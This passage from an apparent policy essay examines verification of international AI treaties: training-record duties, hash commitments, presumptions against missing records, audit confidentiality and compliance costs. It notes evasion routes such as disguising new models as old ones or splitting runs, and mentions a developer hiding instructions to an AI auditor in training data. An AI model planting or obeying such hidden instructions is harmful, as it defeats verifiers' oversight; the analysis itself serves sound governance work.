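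Checkable claims matter for any presumption because a missing record can count against a party only if the agreement has specified which claim the record was supposed to support. A record could support or refute "this run used less than 10²⁵ FLOP," for example, but not "we train responsibly."

### What governments and companies have signed

Six companies signed an accord with the White House in September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "police yourselves". Each company is to form a safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for those controls are due a month later. Stan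 (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no date by which to finish. None of the commitments with deadlines mentions training records, although an auditor might ask for them.

Nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) in Paris on 9 November. The signatories include OpenAI and Anthropic but not the United States or China. Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to support independent evaluation where appropriate. The signatories also promise to share information about serious incidents. They call for quick results on verification, but the declaration contains no duty to keep training records and no presumption about missing ones.

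Washington and Beijing have made narrower agreements. In September they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In November their presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither an incident channel nor human involvement in military decisions requires anyone to document a training run. Between states, part (b) appears to be only a proposal so far.

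### A dispute without agreed records

Without an agreed duty to keep training records, disputes about how a model was trained are hard to settle. Suppose an American developer accuses a Chinese competitor of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The American company has logs showing that linked accounts sent its model two million questions. The competitor replies that it bought its data from a contractor and that the web is full of chatbot text anyway. It has kept no list of its training data, and no agreement required one.

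If the competitor had committed to its data during training, an expert could use a sealed computer to search the files for the logged answers. Finding most of the two million would be strong evidence of distillation, but finding none would help the competitor only if the list was complete and nobody had reworded the answers. A presumption could encourage the competitor to keep the list, but applying it to older models would raise the same objection as the French bill.

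### Start date and older models

An agreement therefore needs a start date and a way to tell which models predate it. The MIRI draft depends heavily on this distinction. As of mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and had released the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using these models, and limit only their further training, to 10²³ FLOP. But the draft requires an inventory of chips but not of models, so a state could train a model in secret and present it as an old one.

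An inventory of models would close this gap. When the agreement begins, each party could hash every model it has above a certain size and publish a single Merkle root, which would reveal neither the models nor how many there are. If a large model that was not in the inventory turned up later, the panel would presume it was new. The party could rebut this presumption by showing, for example, that the same file had been on a public website before the start date.

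The inventory of existing models would have to be due almost immediately. The draft allows 120 days for the register of chips. It estimates that a cluster equivalent to 100,000 H100 chips can perform 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours, so in 120 days the cluster could perform about 10²⁷, more than 25 times the computation used to train Llama 3.1 405B. With the same deadline for models, a state could train a much larger model than that and list it as old. The draft reduces this risk by putting clusters of that size under monitoring on the first day.

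### Size, and models built on other models

The MIRI draft's reporting duty begins at 10²² FLOP, a hundredth of its limit on training. Sixteen H100 chips would need about a week to reach that threshold, so hobbyists are unlikely to cross it by accident. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, and its developer would not have to report it. The draft restricts research to slow this trend, and lets the Technical Body change the thresholds. A lower threshold should apply only to runs that start after the change.

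A clause also has to specify how to count training on top of an existing model. Suppose a company downloads an older model and trains it further with 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, which it doesn't have to report. Twelve successive runs of that size total 1.08 × 10²³ FLOP, which is over the limit for older models. The draft doesn't specify whether successive runs count together. They should count together, because otherwise a developer could avoid both the limit and the reporting duty by splitting its training into smaller runs.

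If the company registered the hash of the model it downloaded, the presumption could apply only to the training it added.

Distillation is harder to classify. The draft's limit of 10²³ FLOP covers training "performed on" an older model. If a developer instead trains a new model from random weights on the older one's answers, the ordinary limit of 10²⁴ FLOP seems to apply, although the new model may acquire many of the old one's abilities. The Technical Body could close this gap by leaving distillation off its list of approved methods. To help resolve disputes about provenance, a clause could require developers to name any model whose answers made up more than a set share of the training data.

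### How long to keep the files

The presumption should last exactly as long as the duty to keep records. If it lasts longer, it will apply to developers who deleted their files when the rules allowed it. Developers can keep hashes indefinitely because a million of them take up only about 32 megabytes, while checkpoints take up far more space.

A violator could hide its model until a fixed period ends, but the model would lose value as methods improve. At the threefold annual rate, a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train would take about 1.2 × 10²³ five years later. The violator would gain little by waiting, unless it used the model secretly in the meantime. Five years might therefore be long enough for a limit on computation. A rule against dangerous training data might need a longer period, since a model that can help someone make a biological weapon may still be dangerous after five years.

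### Who decides

The MIRI draft gives the final decision to an Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China. If one state raises a concern, the other must acknowledge it within 36 hours and provide an explanation within five days. If they don't settle the matter, the Council can approve an inspection. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions. But all the Council's active decisions need consensus, with no exception for a member under suspicion.

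Either country's inspectors can block a training run before it starts if they have doubts, but afterwards the accused country can block both an inspection and a finding against itself. Shifting the burden of persuasion would not change this, because the accused would still have a vote. The accuser could act on its own under Article XII, but the Council would review the action only afterwards, and each country could block a finding against itself in that review too.

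Excluding the accused from the vote wouldn't help while the Council has two members, because the accuser would decide alone. A separate panel that decides by majority would be better. It would have one member from each side and three from countries that both sides accept. The United States and China might refuse to let three outsiders decide. If so, they could limit the panel to technical findings, such as whether a model was in the inventory, and leave penalties to the Council.

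### How a party could rebut

The draft's five days may be enough for an explanation, but probably not for searching old backups and rerunning part of a training run. US tax law allows 30 days just to hand over documents that already exist. A clause could allow 30 days for documents and longer for technical tests, and accept any of these answers:

- the missing record, if it matches a hash the party published during the run;
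- proof that the model is in the inventory of older models;
- records of the models it came from and of any training the party added;
- other evidence that the run stayed within the limit.

The last of these is the only one open to a party that has lost its records completely. Suppose the state in Daley's dispute still has chip logs showing that it used 2,000 H100 chips for 90 days. At full speed, the chips could have performed about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That would disprove the rival's figure of 3 × 10²⁵, but not show that the run stayed below 10²⁵. The state would also need evidence, perhaps from power readings, that the chips averaged no more than about 65 per cent of their full speed. It would lose if the clause required certainty, but might win if it had to show only that compliance was more likely than not, because a large run rarely uses chips much above half their full speed.

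### Strict on declarations, lenient on files

A strict clause is easiest to justify when the missing record is the declaration itself. If the Verifier keeps its own copy of every approval, innocent gaps might be rare enough that a violation is the most likely explanation. A clause could therefore presume that a run without a declaration was unauthorised, but treat missing checkpoints from a declared run as a reason to investigate, because checkpoints are easier to lose.

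How strictly an agreement should treat missing records also depends on how great the risk is. Scher and colleagues think even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is unacceptable. They also warn that once a dangerous model exists, controls must cover its use as well as its training. Someone who shares their view of the risk may accept a few wrongful findings in return for stronger deterrence, while someone who thinks the risk is far lower will see little reason to let a rival punish a state over a missing file.

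### Would states sign?

The major powers seem likely to refuse. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist. In November 2026, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* says that even talks on AI safety are vulnerable to concerns about intent, access and verification.

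A strict clause would add to those concerns. The Technical Body would pass everything it learned to both Washington and Beijing, so each would see much of the other's most sensitive work. States would probably be least willing to declare their military models, and the draft offers less intrusive checks at sensitive sites but no general exemption. After Iraq, a government might also hesitate to sign an agreement under which a missing report could help justify an attack.

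Record-keeping without the presumption has better prospects. In China, Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026) raises the idea of tamper-evident records that developers would not hold alone. Scher and colleagues also describe a gradual route to their agreement. At an early stage, the United States and China would make confidential annual disclosures about their most consequential AI systems, without weights or algorithms, and notify each other before training runs above an agreed size.

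Those notices could start with no penalty for gaps except a request to explain them. After a few years, the parties would know how often honest developers fail to produce a declaration. If that rate were one in 1,000 and the other rates matched the earlier Bayesian example, about 90 per cent of gaps would reflect violations, and the parties could reasonably add a presumption of violation. If it were one in 20, as that example assumed, they should leave the presumption out.

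## Cost estimates: confidentiality and the burden on legitimate research

Even with no presumption attached, a duty to keep records would risk exposing developers' secrets, slow their training and make them store files they would otherwise delete. In 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* judged that states would probably tolerate a smaller verification burden for AI than for nuclear weapons because they gave AI security a lower priority, but that this could change as the risks became more pressing.

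### What a hash gives away

The hash of a file reveals nothing useful about its contents if the Prover first adds a long random number. Suppose a developer hashes its settings without this number, and a rival can guess everything in the file except the number of layers, their width and the learning rate. If these have 200, 100 and 1,000 plausible values respectively, there are 20 million possible files. One ordinary graphics card can hash that many short files in under a second, and the file whose hash matches the developer's gives the rival all three settings.

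Each file needs its own random number, rather than one for the whole archive. In the four-file example of a Merkle root, the Verifier who asks for the checkpoint also receives the hash of the week's log, which it needs to recompute the root. If the log is short and predictable, the Verifier can guess its contents without asking for it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that the Prover hash a description of a training step that includes the run's random seeds, but these prevent guessing only if they are long and secret.

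Even well-made hashes reveal how many commitments the Prover made and when. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders could infer the number of layers and the rough scale of the model, which they say regulators already require developers to disclose. But their design also adds a link to a public chain after every training step. Suppose a rival sees 100,000 links appear over 60 days and knows from power data that the cluster has 16,384 H100 chips. If it assumes the chips ran at 40 per cent of full speed, it can estimate that the run used about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

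The Verifier of a limit on computation is entitled to that figure, but a competitor who isn't would see it too, along with when the run began, how often it crashed and roughly when to expect a new model. The Prover could hide these details by publishing one root every week, whether or not it was training. It should also pad the tree with dummy entries, because the number of hashes needed to open a file otherwise reveals the number of files to within a factor of two. But a Prover that publishes weekly has up to a week to rewrite its log before committing to it. It could instead send each link privately to the Verifier, but this doesn't protect confidentiality if the Verifier is the rival state.

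### What an audit exposes

The greater danger to confidentiality comes later, when somebody checks the files behind the hashes. Baker and colleagues consider declarations of how a developer used its chips far more sensitive than declarations of which chips it owns, because declarations of use contain model weights and algorithms. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, which could help an enemy choose targets but not build a better missile. A rival that steals model weights, by contrast, can use them immediately.

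The simplest protection is supervised access, as in the MIRI draft treaty. Human inspectors can follow up on a suspicious detail that nobody anticipated, but they also remember what they read. Baker and colleagues mention limiting the intermediate results that auditors receive, and cite Harack and colleagues for the more drastic idea of physically isolating volunteer auditors. The isolation would have to last until the secrets had lost their value, which could take a year or more. Inspectors also have to trust that the screen shows the real files, unless they can hash the files on their own computer.

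A sealed cluster requires less trust in individuals. In Shavit's design, a third party or both sides together would run the trusted cluster. It has no outside connection or permanent storage, and it outputs only "passed" or "failed". In the version that Baker and colleagues describe, the Verifier supplies and guards the computers, while the Prover controls the room around them, blocking radio signals, searching people as they leave and checking what comes out. Each side secures what it is most worried about, but both must trust that the other hasn't bribed a guard or hidden a transmitter in a chip.

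Even a one-word verdict reveals information. If a model has up to 128 layers, seven yes-or-no answers are enough to find the exact number, because each answer can halve the range. A thousand answers amount to 125 bytes, far too little to copy 810 gigabytes of weights but enough to expose many of the developer's design choices. The Prover therefore needs to approve the tests or restrict what they can check. Baker and colleagues point out that seeing the tests may also make it easier for the Prover to cheat on them.

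Some AI chips have a feature called Confidential Computing, meant to do the same job without a separate building. The chip runs only a program that both sides have approved and signs the result. Both sides must trust the chip's designer and manufacturer. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of this and related technology.

With a zero-knowledge proof, the files stay with the Prover. The Verifier receives a proof, about 200 kilobytes in the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, and checks it with a public program. It has to trust the mathematics, that program and the description of how the chips round their sums. It still needs the network tap.

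A proof also gives an auditor only the answer to the question it was designed for. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes how a developer could respond to an audit request by computing the answer privately and proving that the computation was correct. For instance, an auditor could learn what share of the data came from a certain source, but only by thinking to ask about it.

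Narrower claims are much easier to prove. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a developer commits to a finished model before the auditor chooses a set of texts, then proves how well the model predicts them. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. The developer keeps its weights and training data secret but has to reveal the architecture. The method saves time by not proving the training steps, so it could confirm how capable the model in Daley's dispute is but not how much computation went into it. Liang and colleagues consider it impractical to prove every training step of a large language model with current techniques.

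An AI system might eventually inspect as flexibly as a human while keeping what it sees secret, because its operators could erase its memory afterwards. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that such systems were one to four years away. It warned that a model capable enough for the work may not be trustworthy and would have to resist manipulation. For example, a Prover could hide instructions to the auditor in its own training data.

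### How much exposure a state will accept

Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) gives a general reason why these protections matter. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it endangers the state's security. When no arrangement does both, states don't reach an agreement, even if both sides would prefer one. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies this tradeoff to AI and describes the ideal check as one that reveals whether a state complies and nothing else. Harack and colleagues also use the tradeoff to analyze AI verification.

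*The Manhattan Trap* gives a pessimistic assessment of AI arms control in general, because civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart and AI will be common in both. An inspector trying to rule out one use has to examine a great deal of work on the other. But the paper says an agreement to control superintelligence development could succeed without an ideal tradeoff between verification and secrecy. That is plausible if governments fear superintelligence enough, since a state will accept more exposure to prevent a disaster than a modest disadvantage.

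Zero-knowledge proofs come close to the ideal check on a declared run, but they don't help with undeclared ones. To look for those, the Verifier still needs chip registers, power readings and visits to data centres, all of which show a rival where a state's computing power is and how heavily it is used. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) also suggests that AI agreements may need on-site inspections and access to code. Better cryptography would therefore remove the worst risk, the theft of a model, but a state would still be exposed in ways more familiar from nuclear inspections.

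### What the 2 to 10 per cent covers

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimated that their design would add about 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. On a $100 million training budget, that is $2 million to $10 million. They contrast this with an earlier estimate they attribute to Baker and colleagues, that zero-knowledge methods would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. At that rate, the same run would cost $50 trillion.

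The new estimate has four main parts:

| Part | Share of training cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing the order of additions | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a model with 7 billion parameters |
| Hashing results during training | 0.5–1.5% | Projected for an improved program |
| Storing the weights from 100 steps | under 0.1% | Calculated from file sizes |
| Proofs for a mix of spot checks | about 0.3% | Projected from an assumed proving speed |

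Only the first row is based on measuring a whole training step, in the eight-chip experiment described earlier. A less refined hashing program added 1.6 to 3.3 per cent. If nobody improves it, the upper end of the total rises to nearly 12 per cent.

The two headline figures also measure different things. The older methods would prove every calculation in the run, after converting all the numbers into a form suited to the proof. The new design has ordinary chips repeat the calculation and proves only that randomly chosen entries in the results are right. For one step of the 405-billion-parameter model, this cuts the number of elementary checks from about 5.5 × 10¹⁸ to 2.6 × 10¹³. At 10⁹ checks a second, a cluster of 1,024 chips would finish in about seven hours instead of 174 years.

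Even this shortened proof costs about $14,000 per step. If the $100 million run has 100,000 steps, the average step costs $1,000 to train, so proving all of them would cost $1.4 billion, 14 times as much as the training. The overhead is low because the Prover proves few steps in full. The estimate includes ten full steps, 10,000 checks of single operations, and several hundred checks of one or more layers. The single-operation checks give broad coverage, but each covers only one operation in one step.

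A limit on FLOP is much cheaper to verify than a general promise to have trained a model as described. A Verifier interested only in total computation could look for specific kinds of cheating, such as a wider model or extra data, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate would cost $15,000 to $25,000. Guarding against any kind of deviation with 500 to 1,000 full-step proofs would cost $7 million to $14 million.

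Existing systems are far from these figures. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* cites a method that proves one step of training a small add-on module for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. Each proof takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. For a model with seven billion parameters, the method processes about 2.9 terabytes of intermediate data, which fit on one chip only because it handles the layers one at a time.

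The 2 to 10 per cent figure also leaves out training that the design doesn't yet cover, including reinforcement learning, runs across several data centres, and models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which use only some of their weights at a time. It also excludes the slowdown when developers split individual layers across chips. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say this could lengthen each step by 6 to 10 per cent, though they expect much of the delay to overlap with other work. The cost of network taps, guards and inspectors isn't included either. The figure is a reasonable target for engineers, but it is too incomplete for treaty drafters to use as the cost of compliance yet.

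### The cost of keeping the files

Storage looks cheap in that estimate because the Prover keeps the weights from only the last 100 steps. Each step's weights take up 810 gigabytes, for a total of 81 terabytes, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues price at about $50,000 a year. They assume a typical step takes about a second, so the archive would cover less than two minutes of training. That works for a Verifier who asks questions during the run, but not in Daley's dispute, where the questions come two years later.

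To answer those, the Prover needs permanent checkpoints from the whole run, including the optimiser's state. A common optimiser stores two extra numbers for every weight, usually at four bytes each, which raises the size of each checkpoint from 810 gigabytes to about 4 terabytes. A transcript with 1,000 segments would then take up about 4 petabytes. At the same price per terabyte, this would cost $2.5 million a year, or $12.5 million over five years, which is more than the entire estimated overhead. Slower archive storage would be cheaper. The Prover could also save fewer checkpoints, but the Verifier would then have to rerun longer segments.

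The Verifier could reduce the bill by choosing its sample soon after the run and releasing the other files. If it did so within a month, the full archive would cost about $200,000. But it could then never examine the released segments, even if new evidence made one look suspicious.

### Small runs and abandoned experiments

Before a large training run, researchers usually do many small ones, trying an idea for a few hours and then dropping it. These experiments are far below any proposed limit, but Shavit's design still requires a transcript for each one that left a snapshot on an inspected chip, because the snapshot alone doesn't show how large the run was.

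An experiment that uses 64 chips for two hours performs about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 1/50,000 of a 10²⁵ FLOP limit. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, the expected number during the experiment is 64 × (2/24) × 0.1, or about 0.53, and the chance of at least one is 41 per cent. Researchers have to commit to their settings and data before they know whether a snapshot will occur, so they must keep records for every experiment, although they can delete the files for the 59 per cent in which no snapshot occurs.

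Most of the remaining files would never be checked. In Shavit's example, inspectors visit 771 of 100,000 chips a year. But researchers can't tell in advance which chips those will be, and under a presumption, one lost transcript from an afternoon's failed work could start an investigation. Shavit identifies finding other ways to prove that a chip took part only in a short run as an important subject for research. A log of how long each group of chips worked together might be enough, and it would be far smaller than a transcript.

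Unusual research would suffer more than routine work. The scheme from Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues needs a program that converts a developer's code into their standard description of a training step, and nobody has built one. They note that a fault in this program would make an honest trainer's proof fail. Each type of chip also needs its own proof components, so a group that invents a new kind of layer or uses uncommon chips might be unable to produce a proof. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers may have to submit a second version of their code, arranged to be easier to check. A large company can assign engineers to this work, but a doctoral student may choose a more conventional project instead.

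### Models assembled from other models

Open-source developers often build on models that other people have trained. Averaging the weights of two models with seven billion parameters each takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ operations, which a modern chip finishes in a fraction of a second. No rule based on the amount of computation would count this as a large run. But the merged model's training history includes that of both original models, and the developer who merged them may know nothing about that history.

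Missing records become more likely as people merge models that are already mixtures. If nine out of ten original models have complete records and somebody combines eight of them, the chance that all eight are documented is 0.9⁸, or 43 per cent. A presumption that a merged model is suspect whenever any of its original models lacks a complete record would apply to the other 57 per cent, even though their makers had broken no rule.

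The duty to document a model should therefore stay with whoever trained it. Software could list a merged model's parents and recipe automatically, and model-hosting sites could record each file's hash and upload date. A violator might still disguise a forbidden model as a merge of anonymous parents that have since disappeared. That would be difficult if the hosting sites kept their records, and the Verifier could ask only about merged models that were much more capable than any known parent.

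### Records that the law says to delete

A training archive can contain personal data such as names, messages and photographs. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can in some circumstances require an organisation to erase their data. A developer that complies deletes documents it needs to reproduce its own training run.

Deleting a few documents can prevent exact replay of much of a training run. Suppose a developer has to erase 1,000 documents, each used once, scattered at random across a transcript of 1,000 segments. About 63 per cent of the segments will lack at least one document, so an exact replay of 60 randomly chosen segments would fail in about 38 of them. Deletions disrupt checks of single steps much less. If the run had 100,000 steps, only about 1 per cent of them would be affected.

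The regulation makes an exception where EU or national law requires an organisation to keep the data. A treaty would therefore probably need domestic legislation behind it, and a voluntary code would not be enough. Legislators could limit the conflict by letting the developer use the retained data only for verification, in a sealed cluster at its own site, and by requiring it to delete the data once the Verifier releases the files.

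If a document is deleted, the Merkle tree still works for everything else. The developer can keep the document's hash, remove its random number so that nobody can test guesses against the hash, and attach a dated record of the deletion request. The Verifier would then treat the affected steps as uncheckable instead of false. This would require changing a rule in the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, under which a Verifier rejects a record if the Prover can't produce a chosen item. A dishonest developer could also invent deletion requests to remove awkward evidence, so a data protection authority might have to confirm the requests when there are many.

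### The objection to California's AB 412

Critics of existing proposals have argued that documentation duties favour large companies. In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed AB 412, a California bill that would require developers of generative AI to document the copyrighted works in their training data and answer owners who ask about them. The group argued that developers could not realistically comply, because no register lists the copyright status of everything in a large dataset. It expected the bill to crush small start-ups and strengthen the biggest technology companies, which can afford lawyers and licences.

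This is a prediction by an advocacy group, and it doesn't measure what compliance would cost. The group's main objection also applies less to the records proposed for AI agreements. To comply with AB 412, a developer has to find out what each file is and who owns it, whereas to commit to a dataset it only has to hash the files it used, which a program can do without knowing what they contain. If an agreement also regulated the content of training data, for instance by banning certain biological sequences, developers would have to classify their files, and much of the objection would apply again.

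The point about competition is harder to answer, because a fixed cost weighs more heavily on small projects. If a record-keeping system costs $300,000 to set up, whatever the size of the run, it adds 0.3 per cent to the cost of a $100 million project but 60 per cent to that of a $500,000 one. Shavit observes that developers would accept a 1 per cent overhead much more readily than a 20 per cent one, and cites arms control research suggesting that the strictest verification can make states less likely to comply.

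### Thresholds, exemptions and automatic records

A threshold is the most direct protection for small developers, but how well it protects them depends on where it is set. At $2 per chip-hour, the price Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use, and 40 per cent of an H100's full speed, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $1.4 million. A reporting duty starting there would apply to well-funded companies and few others. The MIRI draft's reporting duty starts at 10²² FLOP, which costs about $14,000, so it would cover many university projects. Baker and colleagues set their scope much higher, at thousands of chips running for several months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller work.

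Thresholds don't solve the snapshot problem, since the Verifier still has to learn that a run was small. Shavit suggests exempting some chips for teaching and small-scale research, and limiting the connections between them so that they can't easily train a large model together. The exemption would have to be narrow, because if 5 per cent of 100,000 chips were exempt and somebody linked them, they could perform about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year at 40 per cent of full speed, enough for six runs at a limit of 10²⁵. Inspectors would therefore need to check the cables on the exempt chips, which is much less intrusive than asking for every student's training data.

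Automatic logging reduces the work for everyone else. It would make sense to use light records, like those from Vandendriessche and colleagues' platform, for small runs and to reserve heavier systems, such as Liu and Sharma's, for runs near the limit. Governments or cloud companies could supply the light version as free software, which would remove most of the fixed cost that puts small developers at a disadvantage.

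Good records also benefit developers, who can use them to restart a crashed run, find out why a model behaves badly and defend themselves in a copyright dispute. Shavit adds that better methods for detecting false transcripts could help prove that nobody had planted a hidden weakness in a model, and that customers who rent computing power may want similar assurances. But these benefits come mostly from recent and successful runs. An agreement that also requires the files of failed experiments should either fund their storage or let developers delete them soon.
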